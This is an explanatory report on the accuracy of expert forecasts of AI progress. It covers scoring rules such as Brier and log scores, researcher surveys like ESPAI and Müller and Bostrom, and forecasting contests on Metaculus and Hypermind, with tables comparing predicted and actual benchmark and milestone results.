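# How accurate expert predictions of AI progress have been, and how the field finds out what is still unsolved

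## What a forecast about AI is and how it is scored

AI forecasting is the attempt to predict what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, by when, and how work and the economy will change as a result. Scientists have made such predictions since the 1950s, but for a long time they made them in talks and interviews, and nobody scored them. Repeated surveys of researchers, scored contests and standing expert panels came later, mostly after 2015, and left a record that outsiders can check. Governments, companies and research funders use these forecasts to plan, so their accuracy matters.

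A forecast such as "AI will transform medicine within a decade" is hard to check because it fits almost any future. A probability forecast says how likely a stated event is, such as a 25% chance that an AI system passes a named exam before the end of 2027. The question *resolves* when people know the outcome and can score the forecasts. Whoever poses it has to write down beforehand what will count as a yes. Otherwise, as Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, forecasters with opposite views can each claim to have been right. Through their panel, LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute has asked experts questions about AI roughly every month since June 2025. Even with detailed criteria, the researchers had to drop a question about AI in school lessons because so many people had misread it.

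### What people forecast

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks on which people score AI systems. Forecasts of a benchmark score on a given date are the easiest to check. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, the statistician Jacob Steinhardt describes one example. In July 2022 he forecast the best AI scores on MATH (competition mathematics) and MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) as of June 30, 2023. After that date he could look up the two scores, without any argument about what had happened, and grade his own forecasts and everyone else's.

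The time horizon is a newer measure. It is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, and the model may need far less. In December 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours, which means the model fails half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person that long.

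Milestone dates are slower to check. Researchers surveyed in 2019 gave even odds that an AI would write a *New York Times* bestselling novel by 2034, whereas those surveyed in 2016 had put the date at 2059, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). If an AI writes such a novel in 2030, that won't prove either date wrong, because each marks only the point of even odds. Some milestones also have no clear date of arrival. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could choose to do it and succeed within a year, so a task can count as feasible before anyone has attempted it.

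Forecasts about jobs, output or everyday use depend on uncertain statistics. In 2025 the median forecast among LEAP experts was that generative AI would assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030. The panel had shown them a starting value of 2%, taken from an economics working paper. A later version of that paper gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. Measured from that midpoint, the same forecast implies a rise of a little over fourfold instead of ninefold. Scoring the forecast in 2030 will require the same kind of estimate.

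AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI with broadly human-level ability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists eight definitions in circulation, from doing most economically valuable work to automating AI research itself. This review for RAND, an American research organisation, is useful mainly as an overview of the field, because language models drafted most of the text and the staff checked it. It also distinguishes between when a capable system first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it enters widely used products, and when productivity or employment figures start to move. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

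Forecasting websites avoid the vagueness of "AGI" by defining it with concrete criteria. This makes the question answerable but also narrower, and Sarma and colleagues think it probably makes the websites' dates earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions. No AGI forecast had resolved when they wrote in early 2026.

The questions people care about most take the longest to score. Murphy and colleagues hope to shorten the wait by asking the same people about the near and distant future, then looking at what the most accurate near-term forecasters believe about the long run. The plan is reasonable, but it assumes that people who can predict December's top score can also predict when machines will match humans, and Sarma and colleagues warn that this skill may not carry over.

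### From many answers to one number

The median forecast of a group is its middle answer. For a date, this is usually the year by which the group gives the event a 50% chance. For a quantity, each LEAP member gives three values, which they think the true figure has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. The panel's median answers for work hours in 2030 were 9%, 18% and 28%, so the 18% is the median of the members' own medians.

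A median can hide a lot of disagreement. LEAP experts estimated the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. The median was 60%, but a quarter of the experts gave estimates above 81% and another quarter gave estimates below 30%.

The much-quoted dates in Grace and colleagues' survey come from a different calculation. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and read off the year at which the average crossed 50%. Unlike a median of best guesses, the result also reflects each person's doubts.

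The format of the question also affects the answers. Half the respondents named the years by which they would give a milestone a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The others gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The 50% point for machines that outperform humans at every task was 17 years away for people who named years and 34 years away for people who gave probabilities. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they weight the two equally.

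### Experts and superforecasters

"Expert" means different people in different studies. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in the previous year at six leading AI venues, and they caution that these are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting". LEAP's 339 experts are a broader group of 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists, many of them at think tanks.

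LEAP's respondents were not perfectly representative of the people invited. Staff of the top AI labs made up 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents. People with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk, made up 14% of invitees and 28% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for both differences, and the main results barely changed.

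Superforecasters earned the name by being accurate. Most finished in the top 2% in a year of a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, and the others did well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. LEAP includes 60 of them. Their record comes mostly from geopolitical questions, so they know how to forecast but may know little about machine learning, while for many AI researchers it's the other way round. Sarma and colleagues see no empirical basis for favoring either kind of expertise on AGI.

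### The Brier score and the log score

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a penalty. Forecasters mostly use two, which *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) traces to Brier in 1950 and Good in 1952. With *p* for the probability that someone gave to the event:

- Brier score: (1 − *p*)² if the event happens, *p*² if it does not.
- Log score: −ln *p* if the event happens, −ln(1 − *p*) if it does not.

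Lower is better in both. Take an invented case in which two forecasters give an event 10% and 25%.

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Log, event happens | Brier, event does not happen | Log, event does not happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 25% | 0.56 | 1.39 | 0.06 | 0.29 |

Both forecasters thought the event unlikely, but one gave it a much higher probability than the other. If the event happens, a simple count of right and wrong calls marks both as equally wrong. Only a rule that uses the probabilities themselves gives a better score to the forecaster who gave the higher one.

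Both rules are *strictly proper*, which means that people get their best expected score only by stating what they actually believe, as *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains. If someone believes the chance of an event is *q* and reports *p*, the expected Brier penalty is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which rearranges to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The second term doesn't depend on *p*, and the first is zero only when *p* = *q*. For example, someone who believes 25% but reports 10% raises their expected penalty from 0.1875 to 0.21. LEAP can therefore tie its accuracy prizes to such rules without tempting anyone to misstate their beliefs.

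The two rules treat unlikely events differently. If one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens, their Brier penalties are nearly equal, at 0.98 and almost 1.00. Their log penalties are 4.6 and 6.9, and a forecaster who had said 0% would get an infinite log penalty. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) examines the same contrast for rare earthquakes and explains that the Brier score depends on the absolute gap between probabilities, so it suits cases where overconfidence does little harm.

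The choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking. Imagine two events, of which one happens. Anna gave each of them 2%. Ben gave 10% to the one that happened and 40% to the one that didn't. Anna's Brier penalties add up to 0.96 and Ben's to 0.97, so she wins narrowly. Under the log score, Ben wins easily, with a total penalty of 2.81 to Anna's 3.93. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) cites an earlier comparison in which the common rules also ranked real competing forecasts differently. The choice of rule matters for AI because forecasters have sometimes given very low probabilities to things that then happened.

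Anyone comparing published Brier scores also needs to check how they were calculated. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) adds up the squared error for every possible outcome, both "yes" and "no", which doubles the figures in the table above. For quantities such as a benchmark score, forecasters can use the continuous ranked probability score, which in effect averages the Brier score over every possible threshold.

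### Calibration, directional bias and two baselines

One outcome proves little about a forecaster, since an event with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. Many questions are needed to measure calibration, the match between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen.

Directional bias is a separate fault, in which a forecaster's errors run mostly one way, either too slow or too fast. Pooled calibration figures can hide it completely. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to ten statements like "AI will reach this score by December" and 60% to ten like "AI will still be below this score in December". Eight of the "will reach" statements come true, and four of the "still below" statements. The total is twelve out of twenty, or exactly 60%, so the calibration looks perfect even though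 AI did better than the forecaster expected in both groups.

Forecasts of quantities are simpler to check, because about half the outcomes should land above the median forecast and half below. If ten out of ten benchmark scores land above their median forecasts, the forecasts underestimated progress. This evidence is weaker when the ten results aren't independent. For example, one new training method can raise all ten scores, and the ten misses are then closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

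Anyone can get an excellent Brier score on a list of far-fetched events by giving each one a 1% chance, so researchers compare forecasts with baselines that require no insight. The two that matter most for AI are "nothing changes" and "the present trend continues".

Assuming that nothing will change can produce a surprisingly good forecast. *Zeroth and First Order Forecasting*, a chapter from a forecasting course, shows that the average of the preceding five years predicted the 2015 share of social protection in US government spending well. The same assumption failed badly for Covid case numbers in February 2020, when extrapolating the trend worked better. But trends don't continue indefinitely. *Forecasting Zeroth and First Order* notes that if Tesla's revenue had kept growing at its 2015–2020 rate of about 50% a year, it would have exceeded half of the US economy by 2035. It also notes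 that the computing used in the largest AI experiments had grown about tenfold a year since 2012, a pace that probably could not last more than six or seven years before it used up the world's entire hardware budget.

In AI, the two baselines, no change and a continued trend, can give very different forecasts. If the best score on a benchmark was 20% last year and is 40% now, the no-change baseline for next year is 40%. The trend baseline depends on how the trend is extended. Adding another 20 points gives 60%, and doubling again gives 80%. If a forecaster predicts 50% and the result is 70%, the forecaster was right that the score would rise and came closer than the no-change baseline, but did worse than both versions of the trend.

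### Open problems

An open problem is a capability or research question that informed people agree nobody has solved yet. Every forecast of AI progress rests on a view, stated or not, of which problems are open and how hard they are. In autumn 2023, respondents to a survey by Grace and colleagues gave a 50% chance that AI could replicate a high-quality machine-learning paper within 12 years, and that it could do the research for such a paper and write it within 19. The seven-year gap is in effect their estimate of how much harder original research is than replication. They gave 17 years for wiring a new house and 27 for solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics.

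Forecasts of when AGI will arrive also depend on how much the forecaster thinks remains to be done. Sarma and colleagues sketch the typical positions. People who think present methods need only incremental improvement expect AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Those who think a few specific innovations are missing expect it in the mid-2030s or the 2040s, and those who think deep learning, the technique behind today's systems, will hit fundamental limits expect it in the 2050s or later. These positions are idealised types, not survey results, but they explain how two people can accept the same benchmark scores and still differ by decades.

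LEAP gave its members a list of supposed weaknesses of AI and asked them to estimate, for each one, what share of the panel's experts would agree at the end of 2030 that it was a serious cognitive limitation of the best AI systems.

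## Dates for human-level AI, from the 1950s to the repeated surveys of researchers

The first dated forecasts came from the people who wrote the first AI programs. In November 1957 Herbert Simon gave a talk to operations researchers in Pittsburgh, which he and Allen Newell published the next year as *Heuristic Problem Solving*. They predicted that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules barred it from competing, and that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem in the same period.

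IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, so chess took forty years instead of the predicted ten. The theorem is harder to date, because "important" is a matter of taste. A reasonable candidate is the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s that a program called EQP proved in 1996.

Simon went further in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), where he wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, or by 1985. Marvin Minsky wrote in *Computation* (1967) that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". Even on a generous reading of "generation", that period ended in the late 1990s.

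None of these statements came with a probability, so the only way to score them is to treat "will" as 100%, which gives a failed prediction the worst possible Brier score. People quote them today because they failed, so they are also a biased sample. Polls are a better guide to what ordinary researchers believed.

### Polls before 2016

In 1972, the British AI pioneer Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how many years it would take to reach "computing exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". The results survive as five points on a graph, which Müller and Bostrom reprint in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016): 0 for five years, 1 for ten, 17 for twenty, 19 for fifty and 25 for more than fifty. Müller and Bostrom label these as percentages, but they add up to 62, so they are more likely counts of people.

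On that reading, 37 of 62 respondents expected human-level computing by about 2022, which was too early. The field was still much more cautious than the famous predictions. Only one respondent chose ten years or fewer, when Simon's deadline was thirteen years away.

By 2006 researchers had become more pessimistic. That year the AI@50 conference marked fifty years since the Dartmouth workshop that founded the field, and all the workshop's living participants attended. At the conference, 123 people voted on the earliest date at which machines could simulate learning "and every other aspect of human intelligence". About 7% said within 25 years, 41% said more than 50 years, and another 41% said never. Some of the pessimism may come from the wording, since "every other aspect" could include emotion or consciousness. When the organisers asked the same audience about understanding the brain's architecture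 well enough to simulate human thought, only 14% said never.

Müller and Bostrom ran a larger poll in 2012 and 2013. They approached 549 people in four groups and got 170 answers. They asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which they defined as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median respondent gave it a 10% chance of existing by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075.

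The date of 2040 depends heavily on who answered:

| Group | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Attendees of conferences on artificial general intelligence | 65% | 2040 |
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 49% | 2048 |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29% | 2050 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 10% | 2050 |

The people most committed to building general AI were the most eager to reply and gave the earliest date. A related criticism, made in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), is that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading experts.

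The mean answer for a 50% chance was 2081, later than the median of 2040, because the form accepted any year up to 5000 and a few very late answers pulled the mean up. Müller and Bostrom also left out the 28 people who said there would never be a 90% chance, so the median of 2075 for that question is too early as a summary of the whole group.

Müller and Bostrom also asked respondents which research approaches would contribute most to HLMI. Cognitive science came first, chosen by 48%, while 40% chose artificial neural networks, 37% faster hardware and 36% large datasets. Since then, most of the progress has come from large neural networks trained on huge datasets with fast hardware. Respondents' choice of approach had no noticeable connection with the dates they gave, which suggests that few of them derived their dates from a view of how HLMI would come about.

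### Is human-level AI always 25 years away?

Müller and Bostrom warned that predictions tend to cluster around "in 25 years or so" no matter when they are made. The idea comes largely from Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI for *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). More than a third gave a date 16 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts and non-experts placed human-level AI about equally far ahead, which would mean that expertise adds nothing to these predictions.

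Armstrong and Sotala's data do not support their conclusion about experts. In 2016 Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, noticed that the public dataset had no column separating experts from non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column that recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction, for example by citing an authority, and they agreed that this was a mistake. The clustering of dates doesn't depend on that column.

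Specialists gave later dates than the public, however, when *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* put the same question to both. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) gives the median date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as 2061 among AI researchers and 2065 among robotics researchers. The public's median was 2039, more than twenty years earlier.

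In the surveys described next, the expected wait for human-level AI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024, so it has not stayed at 25 years either. The forecast date has moved earlier since 2016, whereas a constant wait would have moved it one year later every year.

### How AI Impacts arrives at a date

The best-known series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts has run four times. It defines HLMI more strictly than Müller and Bostrom did, as unaided machines that can do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. A separate question covers full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers. Both concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

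| Round | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI, 50% chance | FAOL, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts invites researchers who have recently published at leading conferences to take its surveys. In the 2016 round, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the researchers contacted 1,634 authors from two machine-learning conferences, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML. The 2022 round drew on the same two conferences. In 2023 AI Impacts added three conferences and a journal, and Grace and colleagues report that this had no notable effect on the opinions expressed.

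The surveys randomly assign each person part of the questionnaire. In 2023, 1,714 people estimated when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, and 774 estimated when full automation of labor (FAOL) would. Each person made estimates for four of the 39 narrower tasks, so each task got around 250 estimates. The surveys also randomly assign each person to give either years for set probabilities or probabilities for set years, and the person keeps that format throughout.

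*Fitting a curve.* The curve that AI Impacts fits to each person's three points is a gamma distribution, which has two adjustable parameters. With *t* for the number of years from now, the curve gives the probability that the event has happened by then as

F(*t*) = ∫₀ᵗ *x*^(*k*−1) e^(−*x*/*θ*) / (Γ(*k*) *θ*^*k*) d*x*,

where *k* sets the shape and *θ* stretches the curve along the time axis. Two parameters cannot in general match three points exactly, so the fitted curve may miss what the person said by a little.

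The curve also adds assumptions that the respondent didn't state. It always rises to 100% eventually, so it can't represent the view that HLMI may never come. It also extends beyond the last year in the question. If someone gives FAOL a 20% chance within 50 years, the shape of the curve determines when that person supposedly reaches 50%.

AI Impacts averages respondents' probability curves, which is better than averaging their dates because one extreme answer can't distort the ESPAI dates the way late answers distorted Müller and Bostrom's mean. In an invented example, three people give an event a 50% chance of happening within 10, 20 and 200 years respectively, and each assumes the same chance in every year. The average of their dates is 77 years, but the average of their curves crosses 50% after about 26. If the most sceptical person changes 200 years to 2,000, the average date rises to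 677 years, while the crossing point moves only to about 29.

### What changed between the rounds

Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for HLMI hardly moved. A separate 2019 survey, *Forecasting AI Progress*, used a slightly easier definition and also produced a date of 2060. It included some of the people who had answered in 2016, and their combined forecast had moved from 2062 to 2076. The group was too small for the change to be statistically significant, but it gives no sign that these people had come to expect faster progress.

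The forecast date for human-level AI moved thirteen years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. AI Impacts ran the 2022 round between June and August, using almost the same questions as in 2016 (*2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022). OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and GPT-4 the following March, and the next round took place in autumn 2023. Changes in the mix of question formats cannot explain the shift, because even the people who answered in the format that produces later dates gave 34 years in 2023, compared with 37 years for both formats combined in 2022.

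AI Impacts collected the most recent answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026, in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The dates of 2042 and 2098 come from a report in Portfolio, a Hungarian business publication, which also describes the sample. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses and got 2,052 responses. After it removed people whom it had invited by mistake, 1,580 remained. These figures fit together, since 2,052 is 10.3% of 19,874, and AI Impacts gives the same final number. (It also calls the round the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although it lists 2,778 respondents for the year before.)

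The 21-month delay between the answers and their publication matters more than any of this. Researchers answered a year before METR measured Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at nearly five hours. The 2042 date therefore reflects what researchers thought at the end of 2024, and it is out of date as a description of their views in late 2026.

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a much smaller and more recent poll, in which the publication Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in October 2026. Of these, 22% said AGI already exists and another 24% expected it within two years. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. That is far easier than doing every task better and more cheaply than people, so the answers don't show that the expected date suddenly moved from 2042 to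 2028.

Hardly any of the human-level forecasts can be scored yet, apart from those with 10% dates that have passed. Respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2022, and respondents to the 2016 ESPAI gave a harder version of it a 10% chance by 2025. Neither had been achieved by its date, but that was the more likely outcome under a 10% forecast, so it is very little evidence about accuracy.

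### Why two similar questions give dates decades apart

If machines can do every task better than people (high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI), they can presumably do every occupation, because occupations consist of tasks. Full automation of labor (FAOL) should then arrive no later than HLMI. But in every round of the survey, researchers have put FAOL later than HLMI, by 77 years in 2016, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024.

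The two dates come from different people. According to AI Impacts, some participants answered about HLMI and others about FAOL, so no single respondent has to believe in the long wait between them. Because chance decided who got which question, the two groups should hold much the same views, and the wording or the surrounding questions must have produced most of the gap. Commentators have instead read the gap as a strange prediction. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asked whether researchers really expect machines that do everything better than people, followed by generations in which nobody uses that ability.

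Grace and colleagues say they don't know why researchers forecast full automation of labor (FAOL) so much later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). One possibility they list is that only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". A rough calculation suggests that this can't explain much of the gap. In 2023 the combined forecast gave FAOL a 10% chance by 2037 and 50% by 2116, which puts it at around 15% in 2047, the year in which HLMI reaches 50%. For disruption to account for the drop from 50% to 15%, researchers would have to see about a 70% chance of one before 2047 severe enough to prevent full automation. It's possible that most of them do, but it seems unlikely.

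The order of the questions is a more plausible cause. Before people date FAOL, they estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation they think will be among the last to be automated. In 2023, the most common type of answer was computing and mathematical work, named by 91 people, followed by jobs in the sciences, named by 77. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone who is asked only a general question about "every task".

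Some respondents may also picture screen work when asked about "tasks" but hospitals, building sites and physical labour when asked about "occupations". Others may find it hard to consider a profession without thinking about licences, customers and habits, even though they are told to ignore adoption. AI Impacts could separate these explanations by asking some respondents about full automation of labour (FAOL) without the preceding questions about specific jobs.

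Whatever the cause, a gap this large shows that most respondents do not have a settled date in mind. They work one out when asked, and the wording affects their answer. No single ESPAI date therefore deserves much trust. Changes between rounds are more informative, because AI Impacts repeats the same wording. From 2022 to 2024 both dates moved earlier, HLMI by 18 years and FAOL by 66. In the period before that, the HLMI date did not change, while the FAOL date moved 26 years later.

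### The main criticisms and AI Impacts' replies

The most common objection is that the people who answer may not represent everyone invited. Nine in ten people did not reply to the 2024 invitation, and those who did may care more about the subject or expect faster progress. Grace, who has led all four rounds, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the methodology that people underrate the survey because they misunderstand it, which she attributes partly to AI Impacts' brief description of the 2022 methods. Grace and colleagues checked the 2023 round for bias in who took part and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates.

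This check is useful, but it can only compare characteristics that are known for the people who didn't reply, so it can't show whether a researcher who considers HLMI nonsense is more likely to delete the email. The pattern in Müller and Bostrom's four groups suggests that enthusiasm can affect both whether researchers reply and what they predict. The make-up of the sample matters in other ways too, since in 2023 respondents with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents.

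Another gap in the survey sample probably pushes the dates later. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks its 2024 report includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because these companies publish less and less at the conferences from which it draws names. The missing researchers see new systems first, and leaders of such companies tend to expect faster progress than other experts do. Those leaders also have commercial reasons to expect it, so including more people from these companies would change the dates without necessarily making them more accurate.

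In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (AI Impacts, 2024), Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 survey data. He pooled the answers about tasks and occupations instead of choosing between them, and took the median respondent's probability instead of the average. With this method, the median researcher gives full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

Adamczewski also reported how much researchers disagreed. For 2048, a quarter of them gave a probability below 1% and another quarter gave one above 60%, a spread that the figure "50% by 2047" doesn't show. His summary fits the data better than either of the two separate dates, but pooling the questions hides the contradiction between them without resolving it.

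### Scoring the milestones

Predictions about the narrower tasks in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) are easier to score. In 2016, researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones. They gave 20 of them at least an even chance of being reached within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026.

A task can count as feasible before anyone attempts it, so a public demonstration shows only the latest date by which it became feasible. If a demonstration comes well before the forecast year, the forecast date was too late. If the forecast year passes without one, the date may have been too early, or perhaps nobody made the effort.

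The forecast years below come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, rounded to the nearest year.

| Task | Even odds by | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | In 2019 Pluribus beat leading professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players, seeing only the screen | 2022 | In 2019 AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of active players, but it received game data directly |
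| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Still ahead, according to the 2023 respondents |
| Beat novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes of play | 2023 | In 2021 EfficientZero passed typical human scores, but with two hours of play per game |
| Write simple algorithms in clear Python | 2024 | OpenAI's Codex did this in 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do this by 2023 |
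| Beat the best Go players after no more practice games than a human plays | 2034 | No known demonstration |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2050 | In December 2025 Axiom's prover solved all twelve problems, some after the time limit |
| Prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals | 2060 | By 2023 respondents had moved the date to 2045 |

The Go milestone in the ESPAI survey requires a system to learn as efficiently as a person, which is much harder than only beating a top player. DeepMind's AlphaGo had already beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, in March 2016, shortly before the survey began. But AlphaGo had probably played around a hundred million games against itself, and Lee perhaps 50,000 in his life. AlphaGo's win came earlier than forecast by Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best Go programs of the time and guessed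 in 2014 that beating top players might take another ten years.

Researchers predicted dates that were too late for writing, programming and contest mathematics. The largest error was about 25 years, for the Putnam. Their poker forecast was within a year of the result. Their dates were too early for laundry and probably for the Atari task, which tests how quickly a system learns. Nine of the 32 tasks are too few to give an overall success rate, and a stricter reader could reject the StarCraft or Putnam result. Still, the errors run in both directions, and the forecasts that were too late are mostly for work with text and symbols.

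Researchers have updated these dates much less than their dates for HLMI. Across the 32 tasks that appeared in both 2022 and 2023, the expected year moved earlier by only one year on average. It moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11. (A year had passed in the meantime, so the expected wait shrank by about two years.)

Mathematics remained near the end of the list. In 2023 respondents gave AI even odds of solving a famous open problem by 2050, five years after their date for publishable theorems. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites a collection of AI-produced mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026. Mathematicians now have to judge how much of that work counts.

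## Forecasting contests of 2019 to 2022 and how their AI questions resolved

Nobody can score the researchers' dates for human-level AI yet, but three contests asked about nearer outcomes, such as the best score on a benchmark the following June. Sarma and colleagues cite the IARPA tournament of 2011 to 2015 as a precedent. It showed that organisers who keep score can identify people and methods that clearly beat simple baselines.

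### The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament

Metaculus is a website where anyone can post a forecast, and it combines the forecasts on each question using its own formula. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, an American funder with a programme on the risks of AI, commissioned 111 questions about AI progress for a Metaculus tournament with prize money. The questions covered periods from six months to more than six years ahead.

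By June 2023, 69 of the questions had resolved. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) scored the site's combined forecast for each question as it stood when the question closed. The average log score was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved questions on the site that asked for a quantity.

On Metaculus a higher log score is better, the reverse of the penalty version defined earlier. For a question about a quantity, the score is log(*f*/*u*), where *f* is the probability density the forecast gave to the true value and *u* is the density of a guess spread evenly over every value the question allows. A score of zero means the forecast was no better than the even guess. Assuming natural logarithms, 0.701 means that on a typical question the forecast put about twice as much probability near the true value as the even guess did, and 2.17 means nearly nine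 times as much.

The AI forecasts contained some information, but much less than usual for the site. About 30% of them scored no better than the even guess. Prieto suggests that the questions may have been harder than average or attracted less careful forecasting. Part of the gap could also come from how people wrote the questions, because an even guess over a very wide range is easy to beat.

Forecasts made about two years ahead scored no worse than those made less than a year ahead, and questions with more forecasters did not get better forecasts, though both factors usually matter for accuracy. Each question had between 25 and 100 forecasters, and Prieto thinks that each extra person beyond 25 improves accuracy very little.

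To look for directional bias, Prieto checked where each true value fell within the forecast distribution. If forecasts are unbiased, the true values should be spread evenly from the bottom of the distributions to the top. Across all 69 questions they were, as far as a statistical test could tell. The result changed when he separated the questions by subject:

| Category | Typical question | Forecasts of progress |
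|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Best score on a machine-learning test | Too slow |
| Computing | Total power of the world's top 500 supercomputers | Too fast |
| Publications | Number of new preprints in a research field | Too fast |
| Economics | Market value of certain technology companies | Slightly too fast, but within the range of chance |

The errors on benchmarks ran in the opposite direction to the others, so they cancelled out in the total.

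Prieto gives three reasons to doubt the apparent pattern that AI gets better at tests faster than people expect while its effects on the world lag behind. First, most of the top supercomputers run scientific simulations, and some of the fastest have no graphics chips, so their total power is a poor measure of AI. Second, the number of preprints in a six-month period may depend mostly on conference deadlines. Third, most of the questions closed before ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, or very soon afterwards.

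*Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) makes a broader criticism of the choice of questions. It lists some of the tournament's questions, including one on the number of language-processing preprints between 2021 and 2030, and argues that they contribute to a general understanding of the field but don't inform any particular decision. Even a perfect forecast of the number of preprints would not show what the systems in those papers can do. The benchmark questions bear most directly on capabilities, and on those the forecasts predicted slower progress than occurred.

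Forecasters did better on an earlier series of Metaculus questions, from late 2019 and early 2020. This group was a mix of the site's best performers and AI safety experts, and their average score on questions about quantities was 1.766, with no sign of bias. However, only 11 of those questions had resolved, and they differed from the later ones, so the higher score doesn't prove that this group was better at forecasting AI.

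### Steinhardt's contest on MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's research group, which had created the MATH benchmark, opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Entrants gave probability distributions for the best AI score on each of four benchmarks as of June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool for all four years. With 60 to 70 participants, that averaged about $20 per person for each yearly forecast.

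Steinhardt reported the first results in *AI forecasting one year in*:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | Classifying images that an attacker has altered | 70.4% | 66.6% |

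The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. When the contest opened, the best score on MATH was 6.9%, and the forecasters expected it to reach 52% in 2025. It nearly reached that level in 2022. AI systems did worse than forecast on altered images, the only one of the four benchmarks that measured robustness.

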